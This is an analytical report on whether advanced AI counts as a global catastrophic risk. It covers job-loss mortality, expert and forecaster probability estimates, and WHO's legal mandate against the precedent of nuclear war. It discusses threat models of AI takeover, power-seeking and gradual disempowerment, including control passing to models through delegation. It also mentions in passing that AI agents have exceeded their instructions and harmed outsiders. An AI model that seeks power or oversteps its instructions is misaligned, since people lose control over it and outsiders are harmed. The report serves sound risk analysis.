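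The index measures what AI can do, but employers may take years to use those capabilities, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. It also leaves out nursing, construction, farming and all other physical work. Still, an estimate of hundreds of millions of lost jobs seems less far-fetched than it did when no agent could complete 5% of freelance projects.

The best-known evidence that losing a job raises the risk of death is *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009), which matched employment records from Pennsylvania in the 1970s and 1980s to later deaths. Among men who had held their jobs for years, death rates in the year after a layoff were 50 to 100 percent higher than expected. The effect then shrank sharply, but twenty years later the yearly risk of death was still 10 to 15 percent higher.

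Layoffs can harm the people who lose their jobs without raising the death rate of the whole population. In *Are Recessions Good for Your Health?* (2000), Christopher Ruhm found that when a US state's unemployment rate rose by one percentage point, its death rate fell by about half a percent, partly because fewer people died on the roads. He later found that this pattern had largely faded. Neither result applies directly to AI, because recessions end and most laid-off workers find other jobs, which might not happen if machines could do the work more cheaply. But an economy that automated successfully would be richer, and its government could afford to replace lost wages if it chose to.

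People who keep their jobs may suffer too. *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, a review of research on AI in the workplace, finds that automated management can leave workers with fewer decisions to make, which can endanger their well-being. This is a reasonable concern for an occupational health service, but the harm is far smaller than a catastrophe.

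### Handing over decisions

A stronger version of the argument treats the loss of work as a loss of power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People therefore have some influence even where their votes count for little, because they can strike, emigrate or refuse to fight. If AI did the work, the governing and the fighting, people would lose that influence without anyone having seized it.

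The losses could reinforce one another. A company that profits from automation can lobby for laws that favour it, and a government that taxes machines has less reason to listen to the people they replaced. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while losing their share of influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure what they need to live. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a flowchart of the absolute version, in which capable AI comes into widespread use, people lose paid work, and they can no longer afford basic necessities. This process could lead to mass death, or eventually extinction, without violence.

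*Instrumental succession* (Estep, 2026) gives a different account of how AI might come to protect itself and gather resources. Estep, of the Mind First Foundation, argues that today's language models have no fixed goal that would lead them to do this, but that their developers already do it for them. Companies guard the models against theft, buy them chips and electricity, and work constantly to improve them. As companies delegate more of this work to the models, Estep argues, control passes to the models too. Estep compares the process to a car with two sets of controls, in which the self-driving system learns from the driver until the driver's pedals no longer do anything.

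Estep's main evidence is that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic adopted in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. That is a huge transfer of labour, but Anthropic's engineers still decide what to build and review the work. Estep argues that review may become a formality once the reviewers cannot follow the code. His remedy is odd, however. He wants people to merge with AI and avoid unnecessary barriers to its growth, which would speed up the transfer he describes before anybody knew how to reverse it.

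People often delegate decisions and usually take them back if the results are bad, so the argument depends on delegation to AI being hard to reverse. Suppose a finance ministry lets AI draft its budget. In the first year officials check every line, and by the tenth most of those who could have written a budget have retired. The ministry still has the legal power to switch the system off, but doing so would leave the country without a budget. Competition makes reversal harder still, because a company or an army that insists on slower human decisions may lose to one that doesn't.

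Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios show society sliding towards disaster with hardly any opposition. Their feedback only makes matters worse, whereas real technologies meet strikes, boycotts, political movements and new laws. Historians of technology have many examples of such resistance, which makes a smooth, unnoticed decline much less likely. The future could still be dangerous, because Jedlička also expects that fear of advanced AI could cause serious social conflict.

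Strikes work because employers need the strikers, so resistance is strongest while AI still does a minority of the work. People keep a lot of bargaining power as long as AI agents fail on most freelance projects. The argument from slow social harm becomes serious if AI can replace nearly all labour, including police and military work, before people have secured their influence in some other way.

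### AI as a risk factor

Slow harm could also make other disasters worse. The philosopher Toby Ord calls something an existential risk factor if it raises the chance of an existential catastrophe without necessarily being one. His example is war between great powers, which might not end humanity but would raise the chance of several disasters that could.

Kasirzadeh, a philosopher, applies a similar idea to AI. Her "accumulative" hypothesis is that many smaller AI harms wear down a society's resilience until some triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Jedlička's list of these harms includes manipulation, surveillance and loss of trust, economic disruption, insecurity and violations of rights. Most of them also appear in the *BMJ Global Health* analysis by Federspiel and colleagues, which examines how they lead to illness. Kasirzadeh is concerned instead that they leave a society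 unable to cope with its next emergency.

Suppose, for illustration, that the world has a 2 percent chance each year of a shock severe enough to become a global catastrophe, such as a new pandemic, and that one in ten such shocks does become one. The yearly risk of catastrophe is then 0.2 percent. If distrust of official warnings raised that share to one in five, the risk would double to 0.4 percent. Half of that risk would be due to the loss of trust, but in a pandemic all the deaths would be attributed to the virus.

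It is hard to know whether AI raises or lowers that fraction. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average, a larger effect than open conversation had in their own study. AI might spread distrust during an epidemic, but it could also reduce it. Nobody has shown that AI's net effect on resilience is negative and large, which would be necessary to justify the label.

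### Whether slow harm is a catastrophe

A definition limited to events would exclude most slow harm, just as it excludes tobacco. The 2016 definition covers processes, so it would include slow harm, but only if deaths reached the scale of a tenth of humanity. The test most favorable to the argument is therefore 10 million deaths from a process, counted over a fixed period such as ten years.

For work, a rough calculation is possible. The number of extra deaths is *N* × *m* × *r* × *t*, where *N* is the number of people who lose their jobs for good, *m* is their normal yearly death rate, *r* is the proportional increase and *t* is the number of years. Take 300 million people, a death rate of 4 in 1,000 and an average increase of 30 percent, which is in the middle of the Pennsylvania results. Over ten years this gives

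300,000,000 × 0.004 × 0.3 × 10 = 3.6 million.

That would be a terrible toll, but it is about a third of 10 million, the lowest threshold in common use. To reach that threshold, either some 830 million people would have to lose their work or the increase in risk would have to be over 80 percent. An increase that large is conceivable in poor countries, where losing an income can mean going hungry. The figure also counts only deaths caused by AI, and a fair total would subtract the lives AI saved through better medicine and safer work.

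Autonomous weapons could pass the threshold if a large state used them for mass killing, which would count as an event under any definition. Manipulation would pass it only if it led to a major war or the collapse of a health system, and nobody has measured how likely that is. AI can also act as a risk factor by making a pandemic or war worse, in which case the pandemic or war is the catastrophe.

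Gradual disempowerment could be an existential catastrophe without killing anyone, but only if it were permanent, which is hard to establish in advance. Attempts to take decisions back from AI would provide better evidence of permanence than a rise in the share of decisions AI makes, which would not show whether people could reverse it. For example, a ministry could run for a month without its AI systems and record which services failed.

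## How likely an AI catastrophe is thought to be, compared with nuclear war and pandemics

The newest large set of estimates of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute started in the summer of 2025. Its founding report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes monthly surveys of the general public, experts such as computer scientists and economists, and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

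Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of humanity dies within five years. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent if AI improves slowly up to 2030, and 10 percent if it improves rapidly. The estimates for a catastrophe by 2050 were 1 and 5 percent (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026).

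The 2 percent figure assumes slow AI progress and the 10 percent figure assumes rapid progress, so neither is an overall estimate. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. Someone who gave rapid progress a one in four chance, and otherwise expected slow progress, would estimate the risk at 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4 percent. AI agents already complete about two-fifths of freelance projects to a professional standard, which is almost more than the slow scenario allows for, so 2 percent is probably too low as a summary of what these experts believe.

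The panel's median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause was 15 percent by 2100 if progress is rapid. The typical expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI in that scenario, and about 30 percent if progress is slow. Some experts who gave AI a large share expected it to play a part in almost every route to catastrophe, so their figures for AI overlap with the risk of war and pandemics.

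### Counting, modelling and asking

Counting past cases works tolerably well for pandemics. The Black Death is the one clear case in the last 700 years of a disease that killed a tenth of humanity within a few years. Epidemics that European colonists brought to the Americas killed about 90 percent of the indigenous population, by an estimate that ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite, but over generations. One case in 700 years suggests that the chance of another between 2022 and 2100 is

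1 − e^(−78/700) ≈ 0.105,

or about 10 percent. A single case is very little to go on, however. Chance alone could produce this record if the true figure were anywhere from about 0.3 to 46 percent. The past is also a poor guide to a world with vaccines, air travel and genetic engineering.

Counting past events is a much weaker way to estimate the risk of nuclear war, since eighty years without a large nuclear war rule out only quite high yearly risks. It is useless for AI, which has never caused a global catastrophe. Humanity's long survival of natural hazards doesn't help estimate either risk.

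A second method divides the catastrophe into steps and estimates each one. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this for AI systems that seek power, with a deadline of 2070. Hadshar, in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, lists the first four steps:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that can plan and act strategically (65 percent).
- Developers have strong incentives to build and use it (80 percent).
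- Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than superficially attractive ones that would (40 percent).
- Some systems in use do seek power, and cause damage of, say, more than $1 trillion (65 percent).

Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so the chance of all four is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65, or about 14 percent. An existential catastrophe requires further steps, and Carlsmith estimates its chance at 5 percent.

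The multiplication is sound, but small changes in the inputs change the result a lot. Raising each of the four figures by ten percentage points gives 25 percent, and lowering each by ten gives 6 percent. The first step also looks much more likely now than when Carlsmith wrote, and setting it at 95 percent, with the others unchanged, gives about 20 percent. The model helps people find where they disagree, but its inputs are still one person's judgement.

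The third method is to ask people for their estimates, and most published figures for AI come from it. People can draw on knowledge that nobody has put into a model, but researchers cannot check an estimate about 2100 for decades.

### The estimates side by side

The fullest comparison of AI with other dangers comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts who worked in teams and explained their forecasts in writing. Because nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the others would answer. Forecasting closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

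A year later, in 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 1,321 researchers answered this version of the question. In its October 2025 *FAQ*, AI Impacts mentioned another survey, from 2024, whose results were still to come. Kauk was still using the 2023 answers in November 2026.

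The table also includes Toby Ord's estimates from *The Precipice* (2020), which are one philosopher's judgement. The tournament figures and Ord's are given as Hadshar reports them. All the survey figures are medians, and a dash means that these sources give no comparable figure.

| Date and respondents | Outcome and deadline | AI | Nuclear war | Pandemics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2026, expert panel | More than 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid | – | – |
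| 2023, 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, no deadline | 5% | – | – |
| 2022, superforecasters | More than 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 4% | 1.8% |
| 2022, AI experts | The same | 12% | – | – |
| 2022, superforecasters | Fewer than 5,000 people left, by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% | 0.012% |
| 2022, AI experts | The same | 3% | – | – |
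| 2020, Toby Ord | Destruction of humanity's long-term potential, by 2120 | 10% | 0.1% | 3.3% engineered, 0.01% natural |

The tournament's pandemic figures are the sums of separate estimates for natural and engineered diseases, which the organisers collected in a survey afterwards. They had left engineered diseases out of the main tournament because their funders worried about spreading dangerous information.

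Superforecasters thought nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. Dividing their median forecast for extinction by their median forecast for catastrophe suggests that they expected about one in six AI catastrophes to leave almost nobody alive, compared with about one in 54 nuclear catastrophes and one in 150 catastrophic pandemics. This calculation is crude, but it explains why people using the same numbers can disagree about which danger is bigger. Ord rates the risk from AI a hundred times higher than the risk from nuclear war, partly because he counts only existential catastrophes, which few people expect nuclear war to cause.

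The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the tournament experts' median estimates of the risk from all causes by 2100 as 20 percent for catastrophe and 6 percent for extinction, compared with 9 and 1 percent for superforecasters. The experts were therefore more pessimistic about other risks too, though AI was one of the main areas of disagreement.

### Where RAND declined to give a number

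The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the US government to assess six hazards: AI, nuclear war, pandemics, severe climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroids and comets. RAND did this work for the Department of Homeland Security. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) gives frequencies where geological and astronomical evidence allows. For example, a supereruption happens about once in 15,000 years, and an object three kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 10 million years.

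RAND called the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain", meaning that analysts don't know, or can't agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. It gave no estimate of its own for AI, nuclear war or a severe pandemic. For nuclear war, it reported only other people's estimates of the chance of one this century, which range from negligible to more than 80 percent. The lack of a figure for AI is therefore no reason to take it off a list of risks that includes the other two.

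Willis and colleagues had two reasons for not making probabilities central. The evidence on new or poorly understood dangers is so thin that they would have little confidence in any estimate, even one from a careful survey of experts. They also thought the six hazards arise from such different processes that ranking them by probability would be more misleading than informative. Instead, they asked the same questions about each hazard, including how it could cause harm, how many people might die, what it would do to ecosystems, governments and human capabilities, and how good the evidence was.

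RAND found little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling for either the likelihood or the consequences of an AI catastrophe, whereas scientists understand the direct effects of nuclear weapons well and have records of past pandemics. Willis and colleagues treated AI mainly as something that makes other dangers worse, because it has no physical effect of its own. They found "no compelling evidence" that AI could take over and disempower humanity within 30 years, and called the likelihood over a century unknowable.

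The 30-year judgement looks much weaker now that AI leads a substantial share of the research at one leading developer. Even in 2024, a lack of evidence that something could happen was a weak reason to expect that it would not. The assessment is also inconsistent, since one table lists the risk from AI as increasing over the next decade, while the summary says that the uncertainties make the change hard to determine with any confidence. The assessment calls response and recovery "not applicable" to AI because the possible outcomes are so unclear. This is odd, because RAND expected the danger from AI to come largely through wars and pandemics, and the same document recommends stockpiles, faster development of medical countermeasures and better public communication for those.

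### Expected deaths

Multiplying a probability by a death toll gives the expected number of deaths, which allows a rough comparison between a possible catastrophe and a disease that kills people every year. With 8 billion people and 78 years from 2022 to 2100, the superforecasters' extinction estimate of about 0.4 percent comes to

8,000,000,000 × 0.004 / 78 ≈ 0.4 million deaths a year.

The AI experts' 3 percent comes to about 3 million deaths. WHO estimates that malaria killed about 600,000 people in 2023 and tuberculosis about 1.25 million. The lower figure is about two-thirds of malaria's toll, and the higher one exceeds the combined toll of both diseases.

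A fairer comparison also includes catastrophes short of extinction. If each of these kills exactly a tenth of humanity, the smallest number that qualifies, the superforecasters' answers imply about 570,000 expected deaths a year from AI, 480,000 from nuclear war and 200,000 from pandemics. The figures for AI and nuclear war are too close to rank. The pandemic figure is misleadingly low because it leaves out every disease that kills less than a tenth of humanity. One pandemic like COVID-19 in 78 years would nearly double it, adding another 190,000 deaths a year.

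The main drawback of an average is that no year will look like it. If the superforecasters are right, there is a 99.6 percent chance that AI will not cause extinction by 2100, whereas malaria will certainly kill people next year. A government deciding what to fund also needs to know how many deaths a given sum would prevent. Researchers have measured this for bed nets in controlled trials, but nobody has measured it for AI safety. It may be better to spend money on a problem with a smaller expected death toll if people know how to reduce it.

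Noy and Uher (2022), in *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse*, draw on the economist Martin Weitzman to argue that ordinary economic assessment can fail for extreme catastrophes, because the result depends on whether probability falls faster than damage rises. If each tenfold increase in the death toll makes an event only five times rarer, each step up in size contributes twice as many expected deaths as the one before. The total then depends mostly on the largest events, which people know least about. If each step instead makes an event twenty times rarer, the largest events add little to the total. Nobody has data that could show which case applies to AI.

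The result is also only as reliable as the probability used. The lowest estimate that Hadshar lists, by Fodor, puts the chance of AI causing extinction by 2120 at 0.0005 percent, which works out at about 400 expected deaths a year. Because the method can produce either 400 or 3 million, depending on the probability chosen, it is not much use for setting a budget.

### How the question changes the answer

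In a public survey connected with the tournament, the median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was 5 percent when people were asked for a percentage, and about 1 in 15 million when they were asked for odds and given examples of very unlikely events. Wording also affected AI researchers' answers, though probably less, since they are more used to numbers and had often thought about the subject already. AI Impacts asked some researchers about extinction or disempowerment from any future advance in AI, and others about the same outcome from human inability to control AI. The median was 5 percent for the first question and 10 percent for the second, even though the second scenario is one way for the first to happen and so cannot be more likely.

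The researchers' answers may also reflect the evidence poorly. Willis and colleagues note that the median estimate of the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome was 5 percent in both 2016 and 2022. It was 5 percent again in 2023, although AI had changed enormously since 2016. Many people may say "5 percent" simply to mean that something is unlikely but worth worrying about.

Estimates also depend on what counts as "catastrophic". MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk a more than 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, a summary of the same study of 272 experts, says that an outcome qualified if it caused $100 billion in losses or a large intangible harm, such as the collapse of democratic norms. The chances are far higher than the panel's figures, but the financial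 threshold is a hundredth of the $10 trillion in the 2008 definition of a global catastrophe.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally presented one result as a probability when it was a guess about how other panellists would answer. The Institute corrected the wording after readers objected.

### Who answers, and how much they know

People who choose to attend an event on AI risk are more worried than most. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience's median estimate of the risk, before the event began, was in the range of 40 to 60 percent. AI researchers had given a median of 5 percent in response to a similar question, though the wording and date differed slightly. The researchers were not a random sample either, since only about 15 percent of those invited took part. Worried researchers may have been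 more likely to reply, but so may those who were tired of hearing about extinction, and nobody knows which effect was larger.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discusses the survey in the context of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources and has increasingly focused on AI. It reports that critics say speculative futures distract people from present harms such as discrimination and lost privacy. This is a fair concern about priorities, but it is irrelevant to whether the estimates are too high.

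*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists selection, framing and anchoring (the pull of a number a person has just seen) among the weaknesses of expert surveys. It suggests that asking the same people repeatedly, as the Institute's panel does, may help to distinguish real changes of mind from noise. Repeated surveys cannot correct for an unrepresentative group.

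Discussion has not produced agreement. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side in the tournament materially changed the other's views in four months, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the risk from AI. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent, about 170 times lower.

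Different expectations about how soon AGI will arrive explain little of this gap. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the experts' rose from 2 to 6 percent, still six times as high. Much of the disagreement must concern what such a system would do and whether people could stop it. Proof that AI is advancing quickly should therefore raise both groups' estimates but leave them in disagreement.

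The superforecasters' record is mostly for political and economic questions over short periods, so it is a limited reason to prefer their estimates. Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of risk, and the top fifth of the AI experts put the chance of extinction at 0.24 percent. However, that top fifth was five people, and the superforecasters' higher scores came from predicting one another's answers, which is easier in a small group that talks a lot.

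At least one recent forecast of AI progress was too cautious. In the spring of 2026, the panel's experts and superforecasters expected that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80 percent success, software tasks that take a person about three and a half hours, up from an hour and a half. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) notes that one of Anthropic's models reached three hours and six minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. One benchmark does not establish a pattern, but forecasters who underestimate progress will also give too little weight to the scenario they consider most dangerous.

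Kauk asked 241 language models the same question that had been put to AI researchers, and the models' median answer was 10 percent. The middle 90 percent of the models' answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, compared with 0 to 70 percent for the researchers. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating an average of what people have written, since 18 percent of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. The models' opinions cannot yet settle the matter, and someone who gets similar answers from several chatbots may mistake this for independent confirmation.

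### How much probability the classification needs

A danger can belong on a list of global catastrophic risks without a precise probability, as nuclear war and engineered pandemics do, but its probability must be too high to dismiss. Asteroids offer a useful standard, because governments pay to track the large ones even though the odds of an impact in the coming century are only about 1 in 120,000. The sceptics in the Institute's group of 22 put the odds of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 1 in 830, which is more than a hundred times as likely. Fodor's estimate of 1 in 200,000 is below the asteroid figure, so at least one numerical estimate supports the view that the risk is negligible, but it is far from the estimates of both groups in the tournament.

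Most of these figures also concern extinction or the death of a tenth of humanity. An AI catastrophe that kills at least 10 million people, the lowest threshold in common use, must be at least as likely and is probably more likely.

This reasoning can be abused, because anyone can invent a disaster, declare that nobody can rule it out and demand a place for it on the list. An unmeasured probability deserves attention only if there is some positive reason to think the event could happen. There are such reasons for AI, because models already help with biology and agents have exceeded their instructions and harmed outsiders. This evidence is far from proof of a catastrophe, but there is no comparable evidence for an invented disaster.

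The estimates do not support a firm ranking of AI, nuclear war and pandemics, because the order changes with the severity of the outcome and with who is asked. They better support spending a little more on AI. When the tournament's organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the dangers, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share, although their estimates of the chance of extinction differed eightfold. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters were asked to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of the dangers, and they gave the most to nuclear war. Willis and colleagues recommend research where the uncertainty is greatest, and detailed plans once the evidence is good enough to support them.

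## What makes a danger a public health matter: mandates and the nuclear precedent

A danger can be serious enough to deserve public money and still be none of a health agency's business. Somebody who calls advanced AI a public health matter might mean any of three things:

- it could harm the health of whole populations;
- a health body has legal authority over it;
- a health body has something useful to add to what others are doing.

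Harm to health, legal authority and relevant expertise need separate tests, because many dangers pass one and fail another. A new type of human influenza passes all three. An asteroid on course for Earth would threaten far more lives, and health agencies could lawfully treat the survivors, but they have no expertise in deflecting it. By contrast, WHO's members can make binding rules on the labelling of medicines in international trade, even where labelling errors hurt nobody.

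A health body's mandate may also cover a danger's consequences but not its causes. WHO has no authority over power stations, yet its members backed a global action plan on climate change and health for 2025 to 2028, according to WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025). Much of the plan concerns early warning, surveillance and hospitals that can cope with a changing climate. Sometimes a health body shares authority over the cause. WHO works on antibiotic resistance with the international bodies for food, the environment and animal health, partly because farmers also use antibiotics.

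AI passes the harm test if at least one of the proposed ways it could cause mass death is plausible, and causing a pandemic is a plausible one. It is harder to determine whether public health bodies have the authority to act on AI and whether their involvement would be useful.

### What the legal texts allow

The *Constitution of the World Health Organization* (1946) defines health as "a state of complete physical, mental and social well-being", not just freedom from disease. By that standard, unemployment, loneliness and nearly everything else that makes people miserable are health problems, so the definition is too broad to use for deciding what WHO should work on.

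Article 2 of the WHO Constitution lists 22 functions. Most are practical, such as coordinating international health work, helping governments that ask for help and informing the public. A few are broader, such as promoting better working conditions, with other agencies where necessary, and fostering mental health work, especially on matters "affecting the harmony of human relations". The last function is to take "all necessary action" to attain WHO's objective, the highest possible level of health for all peoples. Most of the harms that people expect from AI could arguably fall under at least one of these functions.

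WHO's powers are much narrower than its functions. The World Health Assembly, in which all its member states meet every year, has three main instruments:

- It can make recommendations on any matter within WHO's competence, which governments may ignore.
- It can adopt a convention by a two-thirds vote, but the convention binds only the states that accept it.
- It can adopt regulations that bind every member that does not opt out in time, but only on five subjects: the international spread of disease, the names of diseases and causes of death, diagnostic procedures, the safety of medical products, and their advertising and labelling.

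General-purpose AI is not among the five subjects, although software that reads scans might come under diagnostic procedures. The Assembly could in principle adopt a convention on AI. It adopted one on tobacco in 2003 and a pandemic agreement in May 2025. The tobacco treaty is the more interesting model for AI because private companies made the harmful product. It commits governments, rather than WHO, to regulating those companies.

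The International Health Regulations are the main binding rules on health emergencies. The Pan American Health Organization's *International Health Regulations (2005)* explains that the first version, in 1969, covered six diseases, and that by 1981 only cholera, yellow fever and plague remained. The 2005 revision replaced the list with coverage of any potential international emergency, including the accidental or deliberate release of biological, chemical or radioactive material. WHO's *International Health Regulations* notes that the latest amendments have been in force since 19 September 2025 and apply to 182 of the 196 parties.

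The amended International Health Regulations, which WHO circulated with its *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), define disease as any illness or medical condition, "irrespective of origin or source", that causes or could cause people significant harm. *The Emergence of AI in Public Health Is Calling for Operational Ethics* (Chassang, Béranger and Rial-Sebbag, 2025) treats this as a definition of public health as a whole. This reading is too broad, because the definition applies only within the Regulations, whose purpose is to deal with the international spread of disease.

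### Three AI cases under those texts

The Regulations clearly cover an outbreak that somebody caused with AI's help. A government has to notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event if it meets at least two of four criteria: a serious effect on public health, an unusual or unexpected nature, a significant risk of international spread, and a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade. An outbreak of an engineered pathogen would probably meet all four, even if nobody knew that AI was involved. But the Regulations' definition of a "health measure" excludes law enforcement and security measures. WHO could advise on vaccines, isolation and travel, while the police and security services would deal with the model the attacker used.

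A failure of hospitals is a less clear case. Suppose a fault in one widely used model stops prescribing and laboratory systems in thirty countries, and patients die of heart attacks and infections that doctors would normally have treated. A cautious government might well report the event because it is serious and unusual. But WHO's Director-General can declare an international emergency only if an event endangers other states "through the international spread of disease". In this case only the fault crosses borders. A cloud of poison gas fits the wording better, since the gas itself makes people ill in the next country. WHO could still send help to any government that asked, because its Constitution lists emergency aid among its functions.

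The Regulations and the Constitution are weakest on an AI system that has not yet harmed anyone. The Regulations partly cover potential harm, because they define an "event" to include "an occurrence that creates a potential for disease". Read literally, this might cover a company's release of the weights of a model that can help make a pathogen, but it might equally cover the opening of an airport, which no government would report. The Constitution gives WHO more freedom to act, since WHO can study a danger, inform the public and recommend precautions without an emergency. But neither text allows WHO to inspect a model, demand a developer's test results or delay a release.

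These limits bind WHO but not national health agencies or doctors' associations. National agencies' powers depend on their own country's law, and doctors' associations took up nuclear war before WHO did.

### Doctors against nuclear war

In 1980 a group of American and Soviet doctors, led by the cardiologists Bernard Lown and Evgeni Chazov, founded International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW). They argued on medical grounds that a nuclear attack would destroy hospitals and kill their staff, so doctors could not treat the victims and had to help prevent the war. In *Existential Health Care Ethics*, Kellis (2025) describes the organisation's position as a claim that physicians have a duty to prevent global catastrophe. IPPNW won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985.

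How much IPPNW achieved is uncertain. *Reducing the Risks of Nuclear War* (Abbasi, Ali and colleagues, 2023) credits doctors with helping to end the Cold War arms race by teaching politicians and the public on both sides what a nuclear war would do. Several of its authors belong to IPPNW. The world's stock of warheads peaked in about 1986, but Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power the year before and the Soviet economy was in trouble, so the timing is weak evidence for any one cause. IPPNW's later record is easier to trace. In 2007 it launched the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which won its own Nobel Peace Prize in 2017 for its work on a treaty banning the weapons. No state with nuclear weapons has joined that treaty.

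WHO became involved in 1981, when an Assembly resolution led its Director-General to set up an international committee of medical experts. The committee published *Effects of nuclear war on health and health services* in 1983. A second edition followed in 1987, and a report on health and the environment in 1993. IPPNW recalls, in a statement printed in Peace and Health Blog's *Effects of nuclear war on public health* (2025), that the Assembly called nuclear weapons the greatest immediate threat to human health and welfare after considering the 1980s reports. *Effects of Nuclear Weapons on Public Health* (2025) cites experts who believe the reports also helped to end the arms race, though this is as hard to prove as the claim about IPPNW.

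After that WHO did very little. Vilhelmsson and Baum (2023), in *Public health and nuclear winter*, found that its website mentioned nuclear winter only in archived documents from the 1980s. WHO had a mandate to work on the subject until 2020, but it produced no new report during roughly the last 25 years of that mandate. A mandate is therefore poor evidence that a health body is working on a danger.

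Vilhelmsson and Baum also explain how health bodies could help. The early reports concentrated on the places that bombs would hit, where no medical response is likely to be feasible. Nuclear winter would threaten people thousands of kilometres away, many of whom might survive with enough food, medicine and planning. Countries that had not been bombed would have to do most of the work. Public health researchers already estimate deaths from war and climate change, forecast epidemics and map where vulnerable people live, and Vilhelmsson and Baum want them to apply those methods to nuclear winter. A health body can therefore be valuable against one part of a danger even if it can do almost nothing about another. Vilhelmsson and Baum put current public health spending on nuclear winter at "approximately zero", but they leave open how much it deserves compared with other health problems, which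 is the harder question for a ministry with a fixed budget.

### The question the Court refused to answer

In the early 1990s IPPNW and three other groups led the World Court Project, a campaign to have the International Court of Justice rule on nuclear weapons. Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory Opinion of the International Court of Justice on Nuclear Weapons* (2026) describes the campaign's origins. On 14 May 1993 the World Health Assembly asked the Court whether, given the effects on health and the environment, a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach its obligations under international law, including WHO's Constitution.

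According to the resolution, which is reproduced in the International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), no health service could do much for the victims of even one nuclear weapon, so prevention was the only appropriate response. Prevention required clarity about the law, and states disagreed about it, so WHO should ask the Court to clarify it.

On 8 July 1996 the International Court of Justice refused, by eleven votes to three, to answer WHO's question about whether using nuclear weapons is lawful. A specialised agency such as WHO can request an opinion only if the General Assembly has authorised it to, the question is a legal one, and the question arises within the scope of the agency's activities. WHO met the first two conditions but not the third. The judges held that WHO may deal with the effects of nuclear weapons on health, but that the legality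 of using them is outside its scope. WHO's work does not depend on the answer, because victims need the same treatment whether or not the weapon's use was lawful.

The judges also relied on the "principle of speciality". A state can take up any subject, but an international organisation has only the powers that states have given it and any others it needs to do its job. The United Nations' *Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996*, a summary of the case, adds that the use of force, disarmament and the regulation of armaments are matters for the United Nations itself, not its specialised agencies. Judge Oda, who voted with the majority, noted that WHO's legal counsel had repeatedly warned against asking the Court.

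Judge Weeramantry, one of the three dissenters, thought the question was well within WHO's field. He argued that a country under nuclear attack would have to turn to WHO because its own health services would have collapsed, and that WHO could not plan for an attack, or try to prevent one, without knowing the law. He was right that WHO has to plan. The majority answered that the plans would be the same whether or not an attack was legal. That holds for treatment but is less convincing for prevention, since a clear ban might make an attack less likely.

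The General Assembly had meanwhile asked a similar question, and the Court agreed by thirteen votes to one to answer it, according to Future Policy's *Advisory Opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2015). The Court found that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, but could not decide whether this was so for a state whose survival was at stake. It had therefore refused WHO's request because WHO was the wrong body to raise the subject, not because the subject was unsuitable for a court.

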